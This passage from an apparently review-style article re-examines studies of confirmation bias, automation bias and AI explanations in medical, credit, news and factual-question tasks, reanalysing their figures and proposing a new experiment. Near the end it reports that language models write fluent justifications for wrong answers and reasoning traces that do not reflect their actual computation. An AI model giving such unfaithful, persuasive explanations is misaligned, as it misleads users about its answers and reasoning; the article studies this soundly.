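Rosbach and colleagues take the idea of false confirmation from Rosenbacke, who studied medical professionals using an AI system to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. They report that almost none of the doctors revised a wrong decision after the AI had confirmed it, and that such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The doctors had made these errors before they saw the AI's answer, and the AI failed to correct them. Its confirmation did harm only if the doctors would otherwise have reconsidered or asked a colleague, which the figure does not show.

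Rosbach and colleagues looked for an effect on judgement itself. As in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. The screen also showed the cells the system had most confidently classed as tumour and non-tumour. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The system was a real model that did well on about half the images and badly on others.

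The researchers picked out cases in which both the expert's first estimate and the final one were wrong by more than five percentage points. They then compared estimates close to the AI's with estimates further away. In the close cases, the AI also had to be wrong by more than five points, in the same direction as the expert. A regression gave the weight of each number in the final estimate:

| | Within 15 points of the AI | More than 15 points away |
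|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Confidence in the final estimate (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts gave wrong advice more weight when it matched their own mistake. However, much of this difference could come from how the researchers selected cases, because they kept only those where the expert's final estimate was wrong. Suppose an expert first estimates 30 per cent and the true figure is 60. If the AI's estimate is 60 and the expert adopts it, the researchers drop the case. If the expert stays at 30, they keep it. The remaining cases therefore make experts look more resistant to distant advice than they were. When the AI's estimate is also wrong and close to the expert's, an expert who adopts it is still wrong, so the case stays in the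 analysis.

The weights in the close cases are also hard to separate, as they were under Bauer and colleagues' stricter definition of a match. The experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without AI, and the experiment had no group that judged the images twice unaided to test this.

The difference in confidence, 0.63 points on a five-point scale, is more persuasive because it does not depend on separating the two weights. Still, the expert and the AI may agree more often on images that are easier to read, and the expert may also feel surer about those images. The experts had also rated their confidence in the first round, so comparing the later ratings with those would show how much of the difference existed before they saw the AI's estimate.

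#### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, reasoning that people fall back on existing beliefs when rushed. Instead, it seemed to weaken the bias. It also increased reliance on the AI, from an average of 0.49 to 0.55 on a measure much like the weight of advice. The researchers suggest that automation bias becomes dominant when experts are short of time.

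The evidence for a weaker bias comes from another regression, which relates the initial distance between the expert's estimate and the AI's to the final distance. Every 10 points of initial distance left 6.5 points at the end without the countdown and 5.6 with it.

An expert with no confirmation bias could produce both the 6.5 and the 5.6. If she always moves 35 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate, whether it is near or far, 65 per cent of the distance remains. If the countdown makes her move 44 per cent of the way, 56 per cent remains. The change from 6.5 to 5.6 may therefore be the same increase in reliance, measured differently. Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed weight could produce this kind of relationship, so they added the comparison of near and far advice. They did not repeat that comparison for images with and without the countdown, so the effect of time pressure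 on confirmation bias remains unknown.

### Sharing a gender bias with the AI

A fair AI system may have little effect if its users override it whenever its recommendations conflict with their prejudices. Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) tested this with 280 lay people in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*. Half decided whether applicants were eligible for credit, and the other half predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. Each participant first judged ten people, saw an AI recommendation for each one and then made a final decision.

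In the credit task, one version of the AI accepted 40 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, while the other accepted 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. Both versions were right in 80 per cent of cases. Some participants also saw which factors most influenced the model's decisions overall.

Participants overrode the AI less often when its acceptance rates were closer to those in their own first decisions. They also tended to rate such an AI as fairer. Zipperling and colleagues conclude that people are likely to override recommendations that do not share their gender bias, even fair ones. The result depends on how they measured similarity:

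similarity = 1 − (difference in acceptance rates for men + difference for women) ÷ 2

Suppose the AI accepts 40 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. Anna is more lenient but also treats the two groups alike, accepting 80 per cent of each, so her similarity to the AI is 1 − (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6. Ben accepts 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, so his similarity is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.8. By this measure, Ben is closer to the fair AI than Anna is, even though he favours men.

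The researchers' second measure compares only the gap between men and women. Anna scores a perfect 1 on it and Ben scores 0.8. This measure was not significantly related to overriding in either task. People may therefore have overridden an AI that was stricter or more lenient than they were, whatever its gender bias.

Part of the relationship also follows from how overrides are measured. Zipperling and colleagues count an override whenever the final decision differs from the AI's recommendation. Someone whose acceptance rates are far from the AI's must initially disagree with it on many cases. Even if she switches to the AI's recommendation in half of them, she ends up with more overrides than someone who rarely disagreed.

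The finding about final decisions is better supported. The more the gap between men and women in a participant's initial judgements differed from the AI's gap, the more the gap in their final decisions differed from the AI's. People's final decisions kept some of their own initial bias, or lack of it. Whether or not confirmation bias explains this, a company that removes gender bias from its AI system cannot assume that its employees' final decisions will be fair.

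### Radiologists and the Bayesian benchmark

To show that people respond wrongly to an AI system, researchers need to know the right response. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) estimated that response for 180 professional radiologists, who gave the probability that chest X-rays showed various problems. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI's probability. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

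The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate, even though the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. Seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy when they had been unsure, but reduced it when they had been nearly certain that nothing was wrong or when the AI itself was unsure. A Bayesian who knew how reliable the AI was would not do worse on average with more information.

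Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a version of Bayes' rule in log-odds, with a weight on each source (the full equation also has a constant):

log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI

Bayes' rule requires both weights to be 1. The radiologists' weight on their own view, d, was close to that at 1.10, but their weight on the AI's evidence, b, was 0.29. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The correct answer is 67 per cent, but with these weights she would reach only about 28 per cent.

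This kind of neglect is easy to mistake for confirmation bias, which would require a radiologist to give the AI more weight when it agrees with her than when it disagrees. A radiologist who gives all AI evidence too little weight will often keep her opinion when the AI disagrees, and a researcher who looks only at disagreements will conclude that she discounts evidence against her opinion. Agarwal and colleagues did not set out to test for confirmation bias, and the equation uses the same weight for the AI whether or not it agrees with her.

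The radiologists also made a second error, which bears more directly on false confirmation. The AI's predictions overlapped heavily with what they had already seen in the X-ray, but they responded as if the two were independent. As in the estate agent's case, this makes agreement seem more informative than it is, particularly when the same shadow has misled both the radiologist and the AI. But the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight in general, which partly offset this error, so agreement did not necessarily make them too confident overall.

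### Why added explanations often make no difference

People who agree with a prediction have repeatedly shown more trust, more confidence or quicker decisions in experiments, though much of this is reasonable. Adding explanations has no such consistent effect. For example, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers. The tool suggested six changes to a shift plan. Staff accepted an average of 4.50 changes when each came with a short reason, such as less overstaffing, and 4.44 when it did not. Their confidence also hardly differed.

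| Study | What the explanation contained | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | A reason for choosing the place | None on trust |
| Zipperling and colleagues | The factors most important to the model overall | More overriding in the credit task, none in the crime task |
| Spillner and colleagues | The factors behind each prediction | More switching with texts and bar charts, none with highlighting |
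| Rollwagen and colleagues | A reason for each change of shift | None on acceptance or confidence |

("None" here means no statistically significant effect. With only 16 staff, the nurse scheduling study could have missed a fairly large one.)

These experiments measure something different from those of Bauer and colleagues, whose explanations changed how people thought about borrowers and flats, so the results can differ without conflicting. An explanation can change what someone believes about balconies without changing whether she accepts the AI's price estimate. In Bauer and colleagues' second study, property experts revised their beliefs about the factors that affect prices, but their own price estimates became no more or less accurate.

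The averages in the table may also hide effects that cancel out. A loan officer who thinks job changes matter might accept a prediction more readily when its chart has a long bar for them and less readily when it does not. If half of the charts match her belief, adding charts could have no effect on average. In the employment agency, the effect of SHAP on counsellors' confidence depended in this way on how many of their strong causes it listed. None of the four studies in the table recorded what participants believed about the factors, so their cases cannot be split by whether the explanation matched those beliefs. Selten and colleagues came closest, but their matching explanations always accompanied matching recommendations.

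The AI's prediction may also affect how much attention people give its explanation. Once the prediction agrees with their first answer, they tend to move on, as Spillner and colleagues' participants did when they missed the hidden instruction. They study the explanation for longer when the AI disagrees, which is when the explanation can change their answer.

Explanations can shift attention even when they don't change decisions. Rollwagen and colleagues tracked the eye movements of staff. When the advice came with reasons, staff spent 24 per cent of their time looking at the advice, up from 19 per cent, and 65 per cent looking at the shift plan, down from 73 per cent. The plan is where staff would have noticed a problem that the tool had missed.

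## Do simple explanations strengthen the effect?

Designers of explainable AI often keep explanations short so that people will read them. A common worry is that short explanations also strengthen confirmation bias, because a user can easily find her own beliefs in a list of three or four factors. This can be true only if simplicity makes explanations more convincing, and more so when they match the user's beliefs than when they conflict with them. Researchers have plenty of evidence on how people respond to simple explanations, though much of it does not involve AI. They have far less evidence on whether a match with the user's beliefs makes simplicity more persuasive.

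### One cause or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms. Two other diseases caused one symptom each, so an alien with both diseases would have the same symptoms. When Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96 per cent chose the single disease.

That choice is sensible if the diseases are equally rare, because catching one is then more likely than catching two. In a second experiment, 144 students therefore also learned how common each disease was. The single disease affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens. In one version the other two affected 268 and 280, so if the diseases are independent, the number of aliens with both is:

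750 × (268 ÷ 750) × (280 ÷ 750) ≈ 100

Even when two diseases were twice as likely as one, 67 per cent of students chose the single disease. The share was 39 per cent when two diseases were ten times as likely.

As a group, the students behaved like someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts out thinking the simple explanation is about four times as likely as the evidence warrants. In the version above, that gives odds of 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of the simple explanation, which is 67 per cent. Each student made only one choice, so the factor of four describes only the group. The results could look much the same if some students always chose one disease and others roughly worked out the odds.

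A general preference for simplicity changes the odds people give an explanation before they weigh the evidence. The property experts in Bauer and colleagues' second study instead gave explanations more weight as evidence when they matched the experts' existing beliefs. An explanation could benefit from both tendencies without either strengthening the other, so a preference for simplicity does not show that simple explanations worsen confirmation bias.

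Lombrozo's third experiment comes closer to confirmation bias. Instead of reading the numbers, 108 students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, and later estimated how common the diseases were. The single disease affected just under 7 per cent of aliens. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single one, students who chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent, compared with 8 per cent among the others. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29 and 10 per cent. Lombrozo concludes that committing to the simple explanation distorted students' memory of the evidence.

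However, only 27 students saw each version, and some may have chosen the single disease because they had already misremembered the figures. Lombrozo argues against this possibility, noting that the two groups' estimates did not differ in the versions where the single disease was more likely or nearly as likely. But a mistaken memory matters most where the true figures favour two diseases, because only there can it make the wrong answer seem right.

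The preference was also much weaker when students didn't have to combine probabilities themselves. When the odds were 3 to 2 in favour of two diseases, 61 per cent of students chose the single disease, but only 17 per cent of another group did after Lombrozo told them how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Much of the preference therefore seems to come from the difficulty of judging how likely a combination of causes is. Students without this information still chose the single disease 46 per cent of the time when asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one.

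### Overlooking what an explanation leaves out

One reason for the preference may be that people consider only the causes an explanation includes. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2025), in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, tested this with stories such as one about a museum's antique clocks, which can run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, while worn gears cause one and a winding malfunction causes the other. In one condition, each fault was present in 80 per cent of the clocks. Participants compared two explanations that stated which faults were absent as well as which were present:

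spring-plugs only: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2 per cent of clocks

gears and winding only: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 per cent of clocks

When the faults are common, the two-fault explanation is four times as likely as the single-fault one, because it requires only one fault to be absent instead of two. Yet participants who judged what had caused a clock's problems favoured the single fault by an average of 1.13 on a scale from −5 to 5. When each fault was present in only 20 per cent of clocks, which makes the single fault the right answer, they favoured it by 1.84. Of the participants whose answers the researchers could classify, 43 per cent preferred the single fault in both conditions, and 14 per cent correctly switched between two faults when faults were common and one when they were rare. A separate group judged how common each combination of faults was among clocks in general. Their preference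 for the single fault was weaker, and it disappeared when the faults were common.

In two further studies, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo made the absent causes harder to ignore, for example by changing the story so that the outcome depended on their absence. This reduced the unjustified preference for simplicity, which supports their account of where it comes from.

The counsellors at the employment agency saw SHAP explanations that listed six of the model's 95 features. If people overlook causes that a text explicitly rules out, they will probably also overlook the 89 features left off the list. Overlooking a feature may be a more serious mistake with AI explanations, because an unlisted feature can still have affected the prediction.

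In preregistered experiments reported in *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people favoured the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data even when doing so worked against them.

### When people prefer more causes

The diseases and the clock faults are rival explanations, so accepting one means rejecting the other. Short and long AI explanations are not rivals in this way, because a list of three factors is usually the top of a longer list.

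People may well prefer longer explanations when given the choice. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe an experiment by Zemla and colleagues (2017) on questions such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined the two.

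Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They gave 286 people short stories with one or three details, such as a story about a university having a good year. Participants expected a satisfying explanation to be slightly more complex when the story had three details than when it had one (5.59 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale).

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes combine. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults favoured simplicity most when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as in the alien diagnosis. The preference was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in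 Causal Contrast Situations* likewise found that people would rather name all the factors that together produced an effect than just the one that was missing when the effect did not occur.

A loan default is one outcome with many contributing factors, so it resembles these last examples more than the alien's two symptoms. Lombrozo's results therefore give little reason to expect a loan officer to find an explanation with three bars more convincing than one with ten.

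### Short and long explanations of AI outputs

In experiments, short AI explanations are consistently easier to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked online participants to check whether a system's recommendation followed from its stated rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens and ran to two, six or ten lines. Each extra line added between three and four seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so going from two lines to ten added about half a minute. The longer explanations were also rated roughly 1.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but accuracy hardly changed.

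The researchers chose aliens so that participants couldn't draw on what they already knew about food or medicine. This made it easier to isolate the effect of explanation length, but it also removed the prior beliefs that confirmation bias depends on. Participants' dislike of long explanations therefore cannot have come from having more of their beliefs challenged.

Narayanan and colleagues also cite early results from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people found it harder to predict a house-price model's output when its explanation was longer. The published version of that study (2021) found that a clear model with few features did not lead people to follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped. Making a model easy to understand may not be enough to increase people's reliance on it.

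In *Explanations that backfire* (Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado, 2022), simple explanations increased trust in AI systems. The 573 participants judged systems that decided which patients to treat first or predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. Participants received no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. The simple explanations affected trust and understanding more than the detailed ones, which Ferguson and colleagues discuss in terms of information overload. The amount of detail made no difference to how fair participants thought the systems were.

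Other results point the opposite way. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to rank six explanations of an AI decision, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or a film recommendation. Overall, people ranked the explanation that listed all the causes first for trust, usefulness and understanding, although they found it harder to pick out the important information in it. For the refused loan, however, they preferred shorter explanations, including one that told the applicant what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. These explanations also made a comparison that the full list did not, so brevity may not be the reason people preferred them. Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know what to change.

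Long explanations can also lead people to rely on AI too much. According to Narayanan and colleagues, a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that very detailed explanations increased trust but caused over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A doctor may take a long explanation as a sign that the system has considered everything, even if she doesn't read all of it. If so, shortening it would make her more careful.

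Most of these studies measure trust, satisfaction or preference, but a user can like an explanation without it changing her decision. The "simple" explanations also differ between studies. Some are rules with fewer lines, some are descriptions with less detail, and some are comparisons with another applicant. None of the studies showed one group three factors and another group ten from the same feature-based explanation while also recording what people believed about those factors.

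### Feeling that one understands

A simple explanation could encourage confirmation bias in another way, by giving people the impression that they have nothing left to find out. People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way something works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people who feel sure they know how a zip works often rate their understanding lower after trying to explain it.

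In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people using SHAP. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default for each. Red and blue shading showed how much each of seven features had raised or lowered the prediction. Because the shading showed only one value per feature, it did not reveal how features interacted. The researchers also removed contributions smaller than one percentage point.

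In the larger of two studies, 107 online participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at five stages:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After using the SHAP table | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After answering test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

In the test, participants answered eight questions about what the model would predict for new loan requests. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings fell sharply only when they saw these results. In a second study, in which a researcher supervised 40 participants by video, ratings also dropped when people had to put their understanding into words.

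Participants already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale when they had seen only predictions, so SHAP cannot explain the whole illusion. The SHAP table raised their ratings by 0.42 points. Chromik and colleagues did not test how well people could predict the model's output before they saw the table, so some of that gain may have been justified. They also did not compare the table with a longer or more complicated explanation, so it is unclear whether simplicity contributed.

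The illusion could help a mistaken belief survive. The loan officer sees a long bar for job changes, thinks she now knows how the model works, and has no reason to ask whether the effect depends on an applicant's age or income. A bar that conflicted with her belief might prompt her to ask. Chromik and colleagues did not record what their participants had believed about borrowers, so their data cannot show whether the illusion is stronger when an explanation matches those beliefs.

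### When the AI does what people expect

People seem to want less explanation when an output agrees with their expectations. Riveiro and Thill, in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, showed participants outputs from a text classifier and asked what kind of explanation they would like. When the output was what they expected, most wanted none. Those who did want one preferred to know which features of the text had led to the output. When the output was unexpected, participants agreed less about what they wanted, but those who answered in their own words slightly favoured an explanation of how the system worked internally.

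A short list of features suits people who already agree with the output, and they may look no further once they have read it. It may disappoint people who disagree, because they want to know how the system could have reached that answer. However, Riveiro and Thill asked only about preferences, and people might react differently when they receive an explanation.

Kizilcec (2016) measured how explanations affected trust in an online course where students graded each other's work. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Too much information undid this benefit. Among students whose grades met their expectations, the amount of explanation made no difference to trust.

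This experiment comes closest to testing simplicity and a match with expectations together, and it does not support the idea that they reinforce each other. If they did, students who got the grade they expected should have trusted the system more with a brief explanation than with a full one, and they did not. But the students' expectations were about the grade, not the reasons for it. Students who got a lower grade than they expected may also have been reacting to the disappointment rather than the surprise.

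Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that experts trusted a bad model more when its explanations cited the factors they expected to see. In Ahn and Alikhani's study, 135 of the 698 participants justified their rankings by pointing to particular features in the explanations. One person commenting on the refused loan wrote, "income matters." Such comments were more common for loans and film recommendations than for medical diagnoses, about which most people have fewer opinions.

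Ahn and Alikhani suggest that a short explanation may leave out what a user expects to see, but satisfies the user more than a full one when it matches those expectations. This suggestion is close to the claim that simplicity strengthens confirmation bias, but they offered it as a hypothesis. They did not measure participants' beliefs in advance or vary whether the explanations matched those beliefs. Participants' comments show that people like to see factors they consider important, but that would apply to long explanations too.

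### How a short list could hide disagreement

The proposed mechanism is that cutting a list to a few factors may remove the ones that would have contradicted the user, and that the remaining factors are easy to compare with the user's mental model, which also contains few factors. The sparsity figures from the employment agency are weak evidence that mental models are this simple, but a psychologist's classic estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind at once makes the idea plausible.

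A simple calculation shows what shortening a list does. Suppose each factor has a 30 per cent chance of matching the loan officer's beliefs and a 20 per cent chance of conflicting with them, and that she has no opinion on the rest. If the factors are independent, the chance that a list of three contains no conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent. In 12.5 per cent of cases she has no opinion on any of the three, which leaves 38.7 per cent with at least one match and no conflict. The same method gives the other figures:

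| What the list contains | Three factors | Ten factors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one match, no conflict | 38.7% | 10.6% |
| At least one conflict, no match | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Both | 27.0% | 86.5% |
| Neither | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Shortening the list makes the loan officer far more likely to see only agreement, and also far more likely to see only disagreement, because long lists nearly always contain some of both. The main effect of brevity here is to make explanations more one-sided.

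A one-sided list may be worse than a mixed one, depending on how the user reads them. If she weighs every factor fairly, a mixed list will moderate her view, while a short list that only matches it may leave her too sure. If she looks only for support, as in biased search, a long list is more likely to provide it. About 97 per cent of ten-factor lists contain at least one factor that matches her view, compared with 66 per cent of three-factor lists. She can settle on one matching factor, such as job changes, and ignore the other nine. Short lists could therefore strengthen the bias in some users, and long lists could do so in others.

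Real explanations usually keep the factors with the largest contributions rather than a random selection. If the loan officer and the model are both roughly right about what matters most, the factors at the top of the list will match her beliefs more often than those at the bottom, so shortening the list will remove mostly factors she did not expect. This is the most favourable case for the claim that simplicity strengthens confirmation bias. It no longer holds when the model relies heavily on something she did not expect, such as how applicants charge their smartphones, because that factor will stay at the top however short the list becomes.

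A surprising factor may even have more effect in a short list, because it makes up a third of an explanation with three factors but only a tenth of one with ten. Wan and colleagues attribute the counsellors' poorer decisions about graduates to distraction by one conspicuous factor, college education. But every counsellor who received explanations saw six features, so the experiment could not show whether a longer list would have made college education less distracting.

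Noticing a conflict can also lead to opposite outcomes. The loan officer might reconsider what she believes about smartphones, and the short list would then have weakened her bias by making the disagreement obvious. But if she decides that the model is absurd and ignores it, the short list has helped her keep her belief. Dismissal is a real possibility, because the confident property experts in Bauer and colleagues' study resisted conflicting explanations. Those explanations always had three attributes, though, so the study did not test the effect of length either.

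### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these experiments varied both the length of an explanation and whether its factors matched users' beliefs. The idea that simplicity and such a match reinforce each other is therefore inferred from separate findings, some of which suggest the opposite.

To test whether simple explanations strengthen the effect, researchers could first ask loan officers which factors they think raise or lower the risk of default, and how sure they are. They would then choose real cases in which the model's three largest factors either all match an officer's beliefs or all conflict with them. Because officers disagree, the same case could match one officer's beliefs and conflict with another's. The researchers would randomly assign each officer to see either only those three factors or a list of ten.

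The seven factors added to the matching list of three need to be chosen carefully, because they could change how well the explanation matches the officer's beliefs as well as its length. In one version of the experiment, the officer would have no opinion on the added factors, so any difference between the short and long lists would come from how easy they are to read and compare. In another version, the added factors would conflict with her beliefs, to test whether short lists work by leaving out factors she disagrees with. All the explanations could be faithful, since showing the top three contributions or the top ten is a choice about display.

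The result to look for is a difference between differences:

(short matching − short conflicting) − (long matching − long conflicting)

If the outcome is how readily officers accept the prediction, a positive result would mean that agreement with their beliefs matters more when the explanation is short. This could be because short matching lists are more convincing or because short conflicting lists provoke more rejection. Adding a group that sees predictions without explanations would help separate these possibilities. The researchers would also have to ask officers about the factors again afterwards, because an officer who rejects a prediction may still have learned something from a conflicting explanation.

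Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose officers rate their confidence on a five-point scale, the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, and each of the four groups contains 100 people who give one rating each. The standard error of the result would be:

√(4 × 1² ÷ 100) = 0.2 points

The largest gap in confidence between matching and non-matching explanations at the employment agency was 0.28 points. An effect of that size would be only 1.4 standard errors here, and chance could easily produce it. With 400 people in each group, the standard error would fall to 0.1 and the same effect would be clear. The experiment would need fewer people if each officer judged many cases, but officers who see short and long lists side by side might guess what it is about.

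## Studies of explanations written by language models

A language model, an AI system that produces text, can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, right or wrong. To prepare an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct and, separately, why an incorrect answer was correct. It produced a paragraph of supporting details each time. Unlike SHAP's contributions, which have to add up to the model's actual prediction, a written justification does not have to fit anything the model computed.

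Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described more or less accurately how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

Some models also write a reasoning trace, a long intermediate text, before they answer. Research reviewed by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suggests that the trace is often not a record of the computation, although it looks like one. Models do not always follow their stated reasoning, the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer, and models can reach correct answers after traces that mean nothing to a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the traces, which may lose still more information. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing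 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in an answer.

A user may therefore learn less about the model from a written explanation that matches her beliefs than from a SHAP chart that does. A long bar for job changes in a SHAP chart at least shows the loan officer that the model relies on them, but if a language model writes that frequent job changes suggest an unsteady income, she may learn only that it can produce an argument she finds familiar.

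### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues tested whether such texts help people recognise wrong answers. They recruited 125 people who had finished secondary school and showed each an AI system's answers to eight problems in maths, physics or chemistry. The problems came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so few participants could check the answers themselves. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

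One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The false-trust rate is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have a rate of about 50 per cent.

| | Accuracy | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
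|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. Their figures do not support this for traces, which increased acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but of right answers by almost 14. The group that saw no explanation had the highest false-trust rate.

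People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer. But each group made only about 200 judgements, and accuracy was 6.6 points higher than when people saw the answer alone. That gain is about 1.3 standard errors even if every judgement was independent, so a larger study might find no benefit.

Before seeing each answer, participants said how well they knew the problem. The table gives accuracy first and false trust second, in per cent:

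| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0 / 29.2 | 47.4 / 51.0 | 46.7 / 54.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6 / 33.3 | 61.7 / 41.3 | 58.9 / 43.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 / 21.4 | 51.8 / 44.9 | 57.0 / 48.1 |
| Argument for | 76.9 / 33.3 | 61.0 / 37.3 | 51.2 / 53.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 / 28.6 | 64.0 / 35.7 | 56.7 / 45.9 |

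Arguments on both sides were most useful to people who thought they might be able to solve the problem. People who said they knew the answer were less accurate with this format than with any other, perhaps because a fluent counterargument made them doubt a correct answer. The figures for this group are the least certain because few participants were in it.

Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's only if they said they knew it, and Palod and colleagues do not compare cases where the two answers matched with cases where they differed. The experiment therefore measures persuasion rather than confirmation bias.

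In 83 per cent of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning trace. A different model had written the argument afterwards, which shows how plausible an explanation can seem without being faithful. Participants also accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they did not. The trace may have convinced them, or they may have found it helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

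### Judging the politics of news articles

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gave 124 online participants three short news extracts each. Participants first labelled each extract as left, centre or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a label from the language model GPT-4o, with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and judged the extract again.

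Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75. It rose by almost the same amount whether the AI's label matched the reference label (0.46 points) or not (0.45). The reference label was the publisher's political leaning according to AllSides, a website that rates media bias.

Participants had already chosen the AI's label in 55 per cent of cases where it differed from the reference label, and in 68 per cent of cases where it matched. Agreement with the AI could therefore have raised confidence in both sets of cases, even though the AI's answers in the first set counted as wrong. These averages cannot show whether confirmation bias contributed. The experiment also had no group that judged the extracts twice without AI, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from a second reading.

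Participants changed their label more often with the longer, three-point explanation (37 of 186 cases) than with the single sentence (14 of 186), about three times the odds. Among cases where they had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its label in 32 of 76 with the three-point version and 10 of 68 with the single sentence. This is evidence against the idea that short explanations are generally more persuasive. GPT-4o generated the two versions separately and gave different labels to 8 of the 60 articles, but the difference in switching remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles.

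### Sources, contradictions and evidence

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered eight factual questions each with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
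|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, participants were likely to ask one in 71 per cent of cases without an explanation and 28 per cent with one.

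Kim and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed beforehand, but they used only questions that fewer than half of another group had answered correctly. The wrong answers were therefore the ones most people would have guessed, which probably explains why participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Explanations raised agreement with the right, less intuitive answers by 11 points and with the wrong ones by 4.6 points. If explanations worked mainly by confirming beliefs, agreement with the wrong answers should have risen more. But it was already high and had less room to rise, and the difference may be due to chance.

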